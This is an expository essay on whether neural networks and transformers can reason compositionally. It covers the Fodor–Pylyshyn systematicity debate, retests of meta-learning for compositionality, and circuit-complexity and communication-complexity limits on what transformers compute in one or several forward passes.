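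Chalmers's own experiment was meant to show that the argument fails in an interesting way. One small network learned to compress sentences like "John loves Michael" and "Michael is loved by John" into patterns of 13 numbers. A second network then learned to turn the pattern of an active sentence into the pattern of its passive, using 75 of the 125 possible pairs. It transformed all of the remaining 50 correctly without ever unpacking a sentence into words. This is good evidence that a network can perform an operation that depends on structure without copying the steps of a symbolic program. But the test was easy, because the first network had already trained on all 250 sentences, so only the transformation was new, and the second had trained on more than half of the pairs. Chalmers says that people do not need so many examples and that he did not intend the experiment as a model of learning.

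Fodor and Pylyshyn left connectionists one option, to treat their networks as an account of how the brain implements a symbolic system. Their example was the VAX, a computer of the time, which is electrically a network of elements that switch at a threshold but handles data as an ordinary symbolic machine. Their position amounts to a dilemma in which a network either lacks structured representations and cannot explain systematicity, or has them and merely implements a symbolic theory.

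Smolensky rejected the second option because he thought a network that only implemented a symbolic system would be as brittle as that system. Chalmers replied that compositionality is only one aspect of the mind, so even if networks handle it in the classical way, they may explain perception, memory or categorisation differently.

"Mere implementation" is hardly an objection when the goal is to enforce rules. If the weights of a language model implemented forward chaining, the model would compute what follows from the tank rules. The dilemma matters only for which theory explains human thought, and that debate stalled. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists several networks proposed as answers to the challenge and says that it was generally unclear whether they were.

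### Meta-learning for compositionality

Later work moved from philosophical argument to benchmarks. In 2018 the cognitive scientist Brenden Lake and the linguist Marco Baroni introduced SCAN, in which a network translates commands such as "jump twice and walk right" into sequences of actions. Some of its tests leave particular combinations or lengths out of training, so the network has to put familiar words together in new ways. Solving SCAN takes little beyond reading the command, since the command states the actions and their order. Qi and colleagues imitated this feature by giving their transformers all but the last move of a solution, and accuracy on the hard grid puzzles returned to roughly the level of the ordinary test.

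In 2023 Lake and Baroni published a training method in *Nature*, meta-learning for compositionality (MLC), that they presented as meeting Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. MLC trains a network on many small artificial languages so that it learns the general skill of working out a new one. This in effect supplies the missing half of Chalmers's explanation by proposing that practice makes a network systematic.

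Each language has a few nonsense words that name colours and three that do something to the colours next to them. If "dax" means red and "blicket" means "repeat the colour before this word three times", then "dax blicket" means three red discs. The network, a small standard transformer, receives a query and some worked examples as one string, then writes out the answer one colour at a time. One colour word appears only on its own in the examples, but the query combines it with words like "blicket". The weights don't change after training, so the network has to infer each new language from the examples in its input. A chatbot is in the same position when a user puts a few examples in the prompt.

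In *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026) repeated the training on the 100,000 languages that Lake and Baroni released. Their transformer answered 95.2% of new queries correctly on the 200 validation languages, so they reproduced the published success. Lake and Baroni also gave the task to people, who needed no special training for it.

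### What the retests found

Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the released model that Lake and Baroni had described as "perfectly systematic". They kept the original examples, replaced the query with 100 randomly generated ones, and tested each query with every pairing of words and colours. The choice of pairing should make no difference, since the words are arbitrary. The model answered 51 queries correctly under every pairing, 24 under only some pairings, and 25 under none.

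One of the failures shows how small a change can make the model fail. In the test language, "surround" puts the left colour on both sides of the right one, "thrice" repeats a colour three times, and "after" swaps what stands on either side of it. If blue is the colour that the examples show only on its own, "red surround blue after blue thrice" should give three blue discs followed by red, blue, red. The model gave this answer under 46% of 4,320 pairings. It did not have this trouble with "blue surround blue after blue thrice", but the correct answer to that query is six blue discs, which a model can produce without getting the order right. Accuracy on the failing query also depended on which colour the examples showed only on its own, ranging from 16% for yellow to 62% for green.

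Lake suggested in correspondence that the fixed order of the examples might be the cause. When Goodale and Mascarenhas shuffled the examples, the figure rose to 64%. If a second way of bracketing the query is also accepted, the model scores 70% in the fixed order and 86% after shuffling. But the examples in the test language rule out the second bracketing, and their order should not matter.

They also changed the meaning of "thrice" to other numbers of repetitions. In training, the words that act on colours had always produced between two and eight discs. The model could learn to repeat a colour any number of times within that range, with accuracy falling towards eight, but it could not learn to repeat one nine times, or just once, which means leaving it unchanged. With rules outside the training range, it failed to reproduce answers given in its input. New models trained without rules of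 length four could not reliably handle that length either, although their training included lengths three and five.

These results do not all count equally against Lake and Baroni. As Willkomm and colleagues point out, Lake and Baroni had said that MLC should work only when a new language resembles the training languages, and nine repetitions do not meet that condition. The failures on the random queries count more, because those queries use only words and kinds of rule that were part of training. Some of the 25 complete failures may be due to length if their answers have more than eight discs, but the answer to "red surround blue after blue thrice" has only six.

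Willkomm and colleagues looked for failures within the limits of training. They first examined what the high score on the validation languages had measured. Of the 200 languages, 178 repeated a combination of rule forms from training, and only one contained a form absent from training. Most validation queries were of the easiest kinds. So the score mainly showed that the network could attach new words to familiar patterns.

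Within the trained range of query lengths, the transformer's accuracy fell from 98.4% on two-word queries to 64.5% on eight-word queries. Accuracy also depended on what was new about a rule. When a rule combined a familiar arrangement of arguments with a familiar type of output in a new pairing, the network scored 95%, about as well as on pairings from training. When a rule changed one fixed feature, such as the position of the function word or the number of arguments, accuracy dropped to between 13% and 45%, although the examples demonstrated the new rule equally often. A system that inferred rules from examples should not do so much worse on the second kind of change, even though it lies outside training. The pattern fits a network that substitutes new items into structures it has already learned.

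The most telling experiment combined two rules: f, which reverses the order of its two arguments, and g, which keeps it. The examples showed both rules, alone and in combinations of two. The network correctly answered every query that applied f three times. It failed every query that applied f, then g, then f, and its wrong answers were mostly what three applications of f would have given. When the team tested the inner part and the outer step of these queries separately, supplying the correct inner result for the outer step, the network got both right in 98.8% of cases. With g on the outside and f in the middle, it answered both parts correctly every time but the whole query only 2.6% of the time. A model released by Lake and Baroni showed the same pattern.

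In the water tank example, a reasoner with this problem can conclude that water flows, and can conclude from flowing water that the tank fills, but goes wrong when asked to do both. Lake and Baroni's condition does not cover this failure, since the lengths, rules and examples were all of a familiar kind. It is a failure of systematicity in the sense that Lake and Baroni had claimed to achieve. However, the result concerns small networks trained on a narrow task and does not automatically apply to large language models.

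Lake and Baroni measured success by comparison with people, who also make mistakes. Their participants saw only a handful of complex queries, and neither retest tried the new queries on people. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would do better and would, for instance, have no difficulty with four repetitions after practising other numbers of repetitions. That is plausible, but no one has run the experiment, and people might also get some of the longer queries wrong.

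A good human score would count against MLC as a model of human thought. But even if people scored as badly as MLC, it would not answer Fodor and Pylyshyn, who asked for an explanation of systematicity, not a matching error rate. More training might not provide that explanation either. Training on chains that mix f and g could well fix the failure that Willkomm and colleagues found. But the network had already mastered both links of the chain, and they argue that this training would only add one more structure to those it has practised.

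## What a transformer can compute in one forward pass

The network that Willkomm and colleagues tested could do each step of a chain but not the whole chain. Better training might fix that, but a transformer has a fixed number of layers, so some chains may be too long for it to follow in one forward pass, whatever its weights. Theorists study this question by translating transformers into circuits.

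### Replacing each layer with a circuit

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a transformer with log precision can compute only functions in TC0 in one forward pass. Log precision means that, for an input of n tokens, each number inside the model has a count of bits proportional to log n. A million tokens would allow 20 bits, or 40, or any other fixed multiple of 20. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe the usual method of proof, which builds a small circuit for each part of a layer and then joins the circuits together. For a model whose vectors have a fixed length, it goes roughly like this:

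1. Any function of b input bits is a table with 2ᵇ rows. A circuit can look up a row in constant depth, with one AND gate to recognise each row and one OR gate to collect the results for each output bit. If b is c log₂ n, the table has nᶜ rows, so the circuit has polynomial size.
2. The vector at one position has a fixed number of entries, so its total number of bits is proportional to log n. The query, the key, the value and the output of the feed-forward network each depend on one such vector, and a table can replace each of them.
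3. An attention score depends on one query and one key, which together are still short enough for a table. The table can include the exponential as well.
4. Softmax adds up n exponentials, and attention adds up n weighted values. A table for n numbers at once would need at least 2ⁿ rows. Circuits with majority gates can add n numbers in constant depth, so they take over here.
5. Dividing one sum by another involves only two short numbers, so a table works again.
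6. If the circuit for one layer has depth 10, a model with 100 layers becomes a circuit of depth 1,000. That depth is the same for ten tokens and for ten million.

Only step 4 needs majority gates. In a simplified model with unique hard attention, each position reads the single best match instead of a weighted average. This model has nothing to add up, and Kolaitis and Sengupta report that it stays in AC0.

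The bound does not depend much on the exact precision. In 2025 David Chiang extended it to softmax transformers whose numbers have polynomially many bits, though not to those that use exact real numbers, which no computer can store. The bound is also close to the best possible, because log-precision transformers can compute everything in TC0 if the length of their vectors may grow polynomially with the length of the input.

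### When the precision does not grow

Real chips use a fixed number of bits for each number, however long the prompt is. With a constant number of bits, a softmax transformer computes only functions in AC0, because rounding limits how far it can count. For example, if a program repeatedly adds 1 to a total in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the total stops growing at 16,777,216, because the format cannot represent the next whole number and the sum rounds back down.

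*Encoder–Decoder Transformers* (Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues, 2026) uses a general form of this fact. For every number format there is a cap k such that copies of a number beyond the first k do not change a sum, provided the model adds the numbers in increasing order. The sum therefore depends only on how often each possible value occurs, counted up to k. A circuit can check whether a value occurs at least k times by using one AND gate for every set of k positions and an OR gate to combine their outputs. This takes about nᵏ gates, which is polynomial because k is fixed, and requires no majority gates.

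Ahvonen and colleagues study the original transformer design, which has separate parts for reading the input and writing the output. They leave out positional encodings, the vectors that mark each token's position. Such a model can check whether a text contains exactly five a's, but not whether it contains more a's than b's.

AC0 is technically the right class for real models, but TC0 is usually the better guide to what they could do at the lengths they handle. The AC0 classification treats n to the power of 16 million as a polynomial, which it is only in a formal sense. A model with a context window of 256,000 tokens never reaches a cap of 16 million, so within its window it can count as if it had log precision.

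### Logics that match transformers

Logicians describe the same classes by the formulas that define their problems. First-order formulas use the quantifiers "for some position" and "for every position". With a test for the binary digits of a position's number, they define exactly the problems in AC0. One round of forward chaining is an example, because it checks whether some rule has every premise among the facts. Adding the majority quantifier, "for more than half of the positions", gives TC0. A single fixed formula with majority quantifiers can therefore define anything a log-precision transformer computes in one pass.

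The logic for P instead adds the least fixed point, which applies a definition repeatedly until nothing new follows, just as forward chaining does. TC0 equals P if and only if a fixed formula with majority quantifiers can always replace this repetition, and whether it can is an open question.

Some simplified transformers correspond exactly to a logic. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2024 proof that transformers with unique hard attention and no positional encodings, in which each position attends only to earlier ones, recognise exactly the star-free languages. These are the regular languages that can be described without the star, which stands for unlimited repetition, if "everything except" is allowed. Brackets nested up to a fixed depth form a star-free language, while strings with an even number of 1s form a regular language that is not star-free.

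*Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models* (Li and Cotterell, 2025) identifies a logic that describes exactly the languages that transformers with soft attention, fixed precision and no positional encodings can recognize. The logic can express which token is at a position and whether something was true at an earlier position, and it can combine such statements with "and" and "not". It has no "since" or "until" operator. Finite-state machines that never return to a state they have left recognize exactly the same languages.

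Suppose a log records each time someone opens a valve, closes it or waits. A model of this kind can determine whether anyone has ever opened the valve. It cannot determine, for logs of every length, whether the valve is open now, because a machine that tracks the valve must switch back and forth between two states. Hard attention can solve this by reading the most recent opening or closing. Soft attention averages over all the openings and closings, and without positional encodings it cannot pick out the latest. For the same reason, the model cannot handle brackets nested to a fixed depth, although a recurrent network can generate them.

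Even checking whether a condition holds "at some earlier position" can fail in a single attention layer, because fixed-precision softmax can give a non-zero weight to only a limited number of positions. If too many earlier positions match equally well, every weight rounds to zero and the layer misses them all. Li and Cotterell solve this with a second layer that attends only to matching positions for which the first layer found an earlier match. There are few of these, because the first layer stops finding matches once there are too many, so at least one of the two layers gives the right answer.

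They also trained transformers on a range of languages. The models were 100% accurate on every language inside the logic, even on strings longer than those in training, but made errors on every language outside it, whatever the learning rate or the random starting weights. Theorems about possible weights rarely match the results of training this closely. The result does not carry over directly to commercial models, because nearly all of them represent position in some way.

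### Horn rules in one pass

Questions about Horn rules are among the hardest in P, or "complete for P" in the technical term. The textbook translation that shows this turns circuits into rules:

- An AND gate with inputs a and b and output g becomes "if a and b, then g". Rule 4 about the tank is such a gate, with the filling tank and the shut drain as inputs.
- An OR gate becomes two rules, "if a, then g" and "if b, then g".
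- To handle NOT gates, each wire gets two statements, "this wire carries 1" and "this wire carries 0", and the rules derive whichever is true.

The input bits are the facts. Forward chaining evaluates the circuit gate by gate, and the statement "the output wire carries 1" follows exactly when the circuit outputs 1. Every problem in P has polynomial-size circuits that a simple procedure can generate, and constant-depth circuits can do the translation. So TC0 circuits for Horn rules would give TC0 circuits for all of P.

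Together with Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem, this implies that, unless TC0 = P, every transformer with a fixed number of layers and log precision will fail on some Horn rule sets when it must determine in one forward pass whether a statement follows.

The limit applies to derivations whose number of rounds grows with the input. Any fixed number of rounds can be computed in AC0, so a large enough transformer could handle every rule set that needs at most, say, a hundred rounds. The theorem also doesn't specify how many rules it takes before a particular model must start to fail. It covers only the worst case, so even if TC0 ≠ P were proved, a model could still be right about 99% of randomly generated rule sets if few of them needed long derivations.

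### Parity

Some transformers can compute parity, which is whether the number of 1s in the input is odd. The common but mistaken claim that no transformer can, however large, usually goes back to a theorem that Michael Hahn published in 2020.

Hahn proved that no transformer with unique hard attention computes parity for inputs of every length. His proof fixes some of the input bits so that the attention heads find their best matches among the fixed bits. The output then depends on only a few of the unfixed bits. Flipping any other unfixed bit changes the parity but not the output, so the model is wrong on one of the two inputs.

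For soft attention, he proved a weaker result. Under mild conditions, flipping one bit of an input of length n changes the model's output by at most O(1/n). As inputs get longer, the model's probabilities for "odd" and "even" must therefore approach 50%. But a model that always assigns the correct answer a probability of 50.01% is still always right under greedy decoding.

Circuit theory gives a second impossibility result. Johan Håstad showed in 1986 that circuits of depth h built from AND, OR and NOT gates need at least 2 to the power of about N^(1/(h−1)) gates to compute the parity of N bits, as Chukhin (2026) recalls in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*. Parity is therefore outside AC0, so constant-precision transformers, including those with soft attention, cannot compute it for inputs of arbitrary length.

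Parity is easy to compute with majority gates. A majority gate can test whether at least k of the input bits are 1 if constant bits are added to its inputs. Exactly k bits are 1 when this test passes for k and fails for k + 1. An OR gate that combines the "exactly k" results for all odd k then gives the parity.

Chiang and Peter Cholak showed in 2022 that soft attention can do it as well. A simplified version of their construction uses a transformer in which every position can read all the others:

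1. An extra 0 goes in front of the string, so that even a string of nothing but 1s has a position whose number matches its count. Each of the n positions, including the extra one, starts with its own number i, counting from 0 and divided by n, and a label for whether i is even or odd.
2. The first attention layer takes a plain average of the bits. If k of them are 1, every position receives k/n.
3. The feed-forward network at position i computes max(0, (k−i+1)/n) − 2 max(0, (k−i)/n) + max(0, (k−i−1)/n). This equals 1/n if i = k and zero otherwise, so only position k carries a mark.
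4. The next feed-forward step erases the mark if the label is "odd".
5. A second attention layer averages over all positions. The result is above zero exactly when k is even.

For the string 10110, k is 3. Position 3 gets the mark and then loses it because 3 is odd, so the final average is zero. If k were 4, the average would be about 1/n², which is small enough to satisfy Hahn's bound. Representing that value takes about 2 log₂ n bits, which log precision allows. Chiang and Cholak also showed that layer normalisation, a rescaling step in standard transformers, can enlarge the difference enough to make the model confident. In a text generator, only the last position can attend to all the bits, so it must look up the label at position k with attention sharp enough to separate k from its neighbours.

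Weights for parity therefore exist, though training may not find them.

### The assumptions behind the limits

| Assumption | What depends on it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 ≠ TC0 | Constant-precision models cannot compute parity at every length | Proved |
| TC0 ≠ NC1 | One pass cannot track five cups through any number of swaps | Open |
| TC0 ≠ L | One pass cannot follow every chain of one-premise rules | Open |
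| TC0 ≠ P | One pass cannot answer every question about Horn rules | Open |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis and its strong version | Attention needs nearly quadratic time, in the original proofs | False |
| Orthogonal vectors conjecture | The same bounds on attention, restated | Open, with less support than before |

Both limits depend on unproven assumptions about TC0. The limit on tracking cups assumes that TC0 ≠ NC1, and the limit on Horn rules assumes only that TC0 ≠ P, which is weaker and therefore safer. Because NC1 lies inside L and L inside P, a proof that TC0 ≠ NC1 would also prove that TC0 differs from L and P, but TC0 could differ from P and still equal NC1.

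Nobody seems to have separated TC0 from NC1 or P since Kolaitis and Sengupta published their survey in August 2026. A proof of P ≠ NP would show that TC0 differs from NP, which matters for rules with conclusions like "B or C", but TC0 could still equal both NC1 and P. Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity that he does not expect to see such a proof in his lifetime, "by man or machine", while the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson thinks one could come at any time. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, puts his confidence that P ≠ NP at 96%.

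In October 2026 AI systems refuted three unproved hypotheses that most of the field had believed, which raises the question of how much to trust other unproved assumptions. One was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and the other two concerned the time it takes to find three numbers that add up to zero and to find the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network. Two years earlier Bill Gasarch, who co-writes the blog Computational Complexity, had compared the evidence for such beliefs in a text he later published in the blog's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). His only evidence for the three hypotheses was that attempts to refute them had failed. For P ≠ NP he cited the many failed attempts to solve NP-complete problems quickly, and also the fact that a fast method for one of these problems would give a fast method for everything in NP.

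The limit on transformers depends on TC0 ≠ P, which is believed but not proven. If constant-depth circuits could answer every question about Horn rules, they could do every polynomial-time computation, however many steps it seems to need. That seems implausible, which is a good reason to expect the limit to hold.

Another limit on transformers with several layers comes from communication complexity and doesn't depend on any unproved assumption. But in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Kurtulush (2026) calculates that for a model with 7 billion weights, this limit applies only to prompts of more than 10 to the power of 10³⁴ tokens.

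### Why VP ≠ VNP does not settle the question

Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP might seem to help because it is a lower bound for circuits. It shows that algebraic circuits, which add and multiply, need more than polynomial size to compute the permanent, a sum of products of the entries of a square matrix.

A circuit that works on bits can do more than add and multiply whole numbers, so it may have shortcuts with no algebraic counterpart. Fortnow gives an example in Computational Complexity of how the two kinds can differ. Deciding whether a circuit with just two levels of AND and OR gates can ever output 1 is NP-complete, but the corresponding question for algebraic circuits, whether one computes anything other than zero, has a fast randomised algorithm. OpenAI's proof of the same month, that multiplying n × n matrices takes at least about n^2.25 multiplications or divisions, also leaves circuits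 on bits open. Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) points out that nobody has proved such a bound for them.

Even the Boolean counterpart of VP ≠ VNP would not settle whether a transformer can evaluate Horn rules in one forward pass. It would show that shallow circuits cannot count the solutions of NP problems, a task believed to be much harder than anything in P. Eric Allender already proved this for TC0 in the 1990s. He showed that TC0 circuits cannot compute the permanent if a simple procedure can construct them, as one can for the circuits that simulate transformers. A transformer therefore cannot compute permanents of every size in one forward pass. Evaluating Horn rules is a much easier problem, and Allender's theorem does not rule it out.

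### What the refuted hypothesis had supported

The Exponential Time Hypothesis is the conjecture that solving 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c > 0. In its strong version, the time needed approaches 2ⁿ as the conditions are allowed to become longer. OpenAI's algorithm takes about 2^(n log log n / √log n) steps for conditions of any fixed length, which refutes both. The TC0 bound and the limit on Horn rules do not depend on either hypothesis, so they are unaffected.

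Two well-known results about the time attention takes use the strong version of the hypothesis. Attention compares every position with every earlier one, so its running time grows as n², where n is the number of positions. Josh Alman and Zhao Song showed in 2023 that attention can be approximated in nearly linear time if the numbers in the queries and keys are small. If they are larger than about √log n, no method can do so in much less than n² time, assuming the strong hypothesis. Alman and Hantao Yu argued in 2024 that designs faster than attention must lose some abilities. A transformer can find the most similar pair in a collection of documents, but no algorithm can do so in much less than quadratic time, under the same kind of assumption.

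Both results can rest instead on a conjecture about the orthogonal vectors problem. The problem is to decide, given two lists of N vectors of zeros and ones, whether some vector from the first list and some vector from the second never have a 1 in the same place. If each vector records which words appear in a document, this means finding two documents, one from each list, with no word in common. The conjecture is that no algorithm can do this in much less than N² steps, even when the vectors' length is only proportional to log N.

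The strong hypothesis implied the conjecture by a short argument:

1. Take a logical formula with n variables and m conditions, and divide the variables into two halves. Each half has 2^(n/2) possible assignments.
2. For each assignment to a half, write down a vector with one entry per condition, 0 if the assignment already satisfies the condition and 1 if it does not.
3. The formula has a solution exactly when a vector from the first half and a vector from the second never have a 1 in the same place.
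4. With N = 2^(n/2), an algorithm that takes N^(2−ε) steps would solve the formula in about 2^((1−ε/2)n) steps, faster than the strong hypothesis allowed.

The argument works in only one direction, so a fast algorithm for formulas does not give a fast one for vectors. Chukhin notes that the conjecture is still open. The best known algorithm for vectors of length c log N saves less time as c grows. The limits on attention can therefore still hold as consequences of the conjecture, but the conjecture has lost its main support.

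Some support remains for longer vectors. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) lists the hypothesis that solving formulas whose conditions may have any length takes nearly 2ⁿ steps. The new algorithms do not refute it, and the four-step argument works with it too. But such formulas can have far more conditions than variables, and each condition adds an entry to the vectors, so the argument does not cover vectors of length proportional to log N, which Alman and Song's bound needs.

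Chukhin also proved, without unproven assumptions, that constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates need nearly N² gates for the problem when the vectors are somewhat longer than log N. This is evidence for the conjecture, but these circuits lack the majority gates that attention with log precision needs to compute its sums.

The refutation has little practical effect on logical reasoning. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every assignment on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and conditions, which includes every input that fits into a computer. Brunner and colleagues propose returning to a 1990 hypothesis that, in effect, 3-SAT cannot be solved in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any ε > 0. The new running time is consistent with this hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, reasoning with rules that have conclusions like "B or C" still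 takes nearly exponential time in the worst case, for a transformer or any other program.

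## Composing two functions: a proof that one layer is not enough

The limit on Horn rules applies only to long derivations and depends on an unproved assumption. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) proves without such an assumption that a single attention layer cannot reliably perform even two lookups in a row if the tables it searches are large enough. Højer cites this paper as evidence that language models cannot enforce logical structures.

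### The task and the theorem

Suppose a prompt lists facts such as "Ann's parent is Ben" and "Ben's parent is Cleo", with one parent per person, and then asks for Ann's grandparent. Answering takes two lookups, first Ann's parent and then Ben's. This is the composition of two functions, f(g(x)), where g maps each child to a parent and f maps each parent to a grandparent. It is also one application of a Horn rule with two premises: if y is x's parent and z is y's parent, then z is x's grandparent.

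Let each of the three generations have n people. The theorem concerns a single transformer layer with H attention heads, each of which outputs d numbers of p bits. If

H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n

then the layer gets the grandparent wrong for some set of facts and some question. The theorem also bounds how often this happens. Let R be the shortfall, n log₂ n − H(d + 1)p. If the facts are random, the layer is wrong with probability at least R / (3n log₂ n).

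Suppose a layer has 4 heads, 64 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, and each generation has 1,024 people. The left side of the inequality is 4 × 65 × 16 = 4,160 bits, and the right side is 1,024 × 10 = 10,240 bits. The shortfall is 6,080 bits, so the layer gets at least 6,080 / 30,720, or about 20%, of random questions wrong.

### Counting the bits

The proof uses communication complexity, which studies how many bits people must exchange when each holds a different part of an input. Only the messages are counted, so each person can do unlimited computation. Here Faye knows f, Grace knows g, and Xavier has to answer the question about x. All three know x. Faye and Grace may each send Xavier a message but may not talk to each other.

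1. Grace can simply tell Xavier g(x), so he knows that Ann's parent is Ben.
2. Faye does not know that the question has led to Ben. Her message has to prepare Xavier for any of the n parents.
3. Each of the n parents can have any of n people as a parent, so there are nⁿ possible tables for f. Telling them all apart takes log₂(nⁿ) = n log₂ n bits.
4. If Faye sends fewer bits, two different tables must lead to the same message. These tables differ for at least one person. If the question leads to that person, Xavier will be wrong for one of the two tables.

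A transformer layer would give the three a way to communicate. At the position of the question, each head computes a weighted average over all the tokens. Both parts of that average are sums, so they split according to who supplied the tokens:

result = (F + G + X) / (F′ + G′ + X′)

F is the sum of exp(score) × value over Faye's tokens, and F′ is the sum of exp(score) alone. Faye can compute both, because the scores depend only on her own tokens and on x. F has d numbers and F′ is a single number, so at p bits each she sends Xavier (d + 1)p bits per head, or H(d + 1)p in total. If the layer always answered correctly, Xavier could too, which is impossible by step 4 when H(d + 1)p is less than n log₂ n.

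The argument allows unlimited computation, so a larger feed-forward network would not help. The limit is how much information attention can bring to one position. An attention head compares keys with a query vector, and a single layer forms that vector before the fact that Ann's parent is Ben has reached the position. The head can therefore look up facts about Ann but not about Ben.

Peng and colleagues point out that the function g hardly matters to the proof. The same argument applies to a list of birthplaces followed by "where was Einstein born?", if the answer must appear at the last token. In a one-layer model, the query vector at the last token cannot depend on the word "Einstein", so the model fails at even a single lookup.

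The bound on the error rate is close to the best this method can give. In the example above, Faye could use her 4,160 bits to spell out 416 of the 1,024 entries in her table. Xavier would then be wrong at most 59% of the time, about three times the lower bound. But Faye can send any message of that length, while a real layer can only send sums of exponentials, so the layer may do much worse.

### How large the tables have to be

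OpenAI and Meta have published the dimensions of GPT-3 and Llama 3.1 8B. With 16 bits per number, a single layer taken from each model gives these thresholds:

| | GPT-3 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Heads (H) | 96 | 32 |
| Numbers per head (d) | 128 | 128 |
| H(d + 1)p | 198,144 bits | 66,048 bits |
| People per generation before the theorem applies | 14,350 | 5,335 |
| People per generation before it implies 10% errors | about 19,800 | about 7,350 |
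| Facts in the prompt when it first applies | 28,700 | 10,670 |
| Longest prompt | 2,048 tokens | about 131,000 tokens |
| Layers in the whole model | 96 | 32 |

Many programs use 32 bits to store the sums inside attention, which would nearly double the number of people. The theorem has no practical consequence for GPT-3, because its longest prompt could describe only 1,024 people per generation, even at one token per fact. The facts would fit in Llama's prompt, taking up about 75,000 tokens at seven tokens per fact.

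Peng and colleagues write that the limit applies once the domain is larger than the dimension parameters, "which are typically in the hundreds". That is misleading, because the inequality contains the product of the number of heads, the length of each head's output and the bits per number. They also call d the embedding dimension in the theorem. That term usually means the length of a model's whole vector at one position (12,288 for GPT-3), but the proof counts only the numbers that one head outputs.

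The paper's appendix shows that in January 2024, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Bard, then Google's chatbot, gave wrong answers to puzzles with a handful of facts. One prompt states that Alice is Bob's younger sister and that Bob is Tim's elder brother, and asks whether Alice is younger than Tim. All three models answered yes, although the facts do not settle the question. The theorem cannot explain such errors, because the puzzles are thousands of times too small for it to apply, the models have many layers, and they could reason step by step.

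### Adding a second layer

Two layers can easily answer the grandparent question. The first layer brings "Ben" to the position of the question, and the second uses "Ben" to find the next fact. If each fact occupies one position, the size of the layers only has to grow like a power of log n. In ordinary text a fact spans several tokens, so an earlier layer also has to combine its two names at one position.

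Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved an equally sharp difference for a simpler task. The model must find the last earlier occurrence of the current token and output the token that followed it. Attention heads that do this, called induction heads, are common in trained language models. To solve the task, a one-layer transformer needs a size (heads × dimension × precision) that grows in proportion to the length of the text. A two-layer transformer can solve it with a fixed number of heads and a fixed dimension, and only its precision has to grow, in proportion to the logarithm of the length.

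A similar gap appears in depth-first search, which follows arrows from node to node in a graph and backs up when it reaches a dead end. If every arrow stands for a rule with one premise, this search determines whether one statement follows from another. In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) prove that for graphs with N nodes and many arrows, one layer needs a size proportional to N² just to pick the next node. Two layers of size about N log N can carry out the whole search if the model writes down each node it visits. They checked their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematics.

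### Longer chains

A transformer can follow a chain of a thousand lookups with about eleven layers, rather than one layer per lookup, in a task that Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) call k-hop induction heads in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*. Each hop goes from a token to the one that followed its last earlier occurrence, and the next hop starts from there. In the text "baebcabebdea", the final "a" leads to a "b" and that "b" leads to "c". Their construction handles k hops with ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers and one head per layer, where the brackets mean rounding down.

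Each layer can double the distance covered. Once each position has a pointer to the place one hop away, the next layer can read the pointer stored there, which gives two hops. Repeating this gives four hops, then eight. By this count, 32 layers are enough for more than a billion hops. The method works in a text generator because every hop leads to an earlier position, whose pointer the model has already computed.

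They also trained small transformers on sequences of 100 tokens with up to 16 hops. Four-layer models performed well up to 4 hops, five-layer models up to 8, and six-layer models up to 16. These depths match the construction exactly. Under a standard conjecture about parallel computing, no narrow transformer can do the task with substantially fewer layers.

*Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) uses the same doubling for a harder case, where the chain also includes list reorderings that the model must store in its weights. Composing k steps takes log₂ k + 1 layers, but the model's vectors have to grow with k and with the length of the list.

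A one-layer model cannot use doubling, even if it writes intermediate tokens. Peng and colleagues proved that, for some chains of lookups, the number of intermediate tokens it needs grows at least in proportion to √(n / (Hdp)). The proof uses pointer chasing, a problem already known to be hard, in which Alice and Bob each hold half of a table and must follow a chain of lookups that alternates between the halves. If they have fewer exchanges than the chain has links, they must send far more bits. A one-layer model that solved such chains would let them solve the problem with one pair of short messages per intermediate token, so if it used too few tokens, they would send fewer bits than the problem requires.

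This bound needs an even larger table than the first one to take effect. With the constant used in the proof, the theorem would require ten steps from a layer of GPT-3's size only once the table had about 200 billion entries. In *Ehrenfeucht-Haussler Rank and Chain of Thought*, Barceló, Kozachinskiy and Steifer (2025) show that a single layer with hard attention, where each head reads only its best match, needs exactly ℓ steps for a chain of ℓ lookups. A person with a pencil would also need about one written step per lookup, though Peng and colleagues present their result as a weakness of chain of thought.

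### A bound for several layers

In *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) extended the communication argument to any fixed number of layers, again without unproved assumptions. Their task has to prevent the doubling trick from working. It is like a prompt with L railway timetables, one for each stage of a journey. To find the next station, a traveller looks up the current station and the line to take from it. The prompt lists the last stage's timetable first, and gives the starting station and the lines only at the end.

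Each position in a text generator can read only what comes before it, so the generator processes the timetables without any information about the lines. It therefore cannot join two timetables into one in advance, and has to follow the journey stage by stage from the end of the prompt. If every position in a transformer can read the whole prompt, the transformer can join neighbouring timetables in pairs, so it needs only about log L layers.

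In the proof, each timetable belongs to a different person, and each layer is one round of messages. The timetables for later stages are much longer than those for earlier ones, so nobody can pass one on in full. Chen and colleagues show, round by round, that many possible timetables produce the same messages. After L rounds, the person who has to answer still cannot tell apart two timetables that lead to different destinations.

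The result is that a text generator with L layers cannot do the task for prompts of n tokens if

Hdp ≤ n^(1/16ᴸ)

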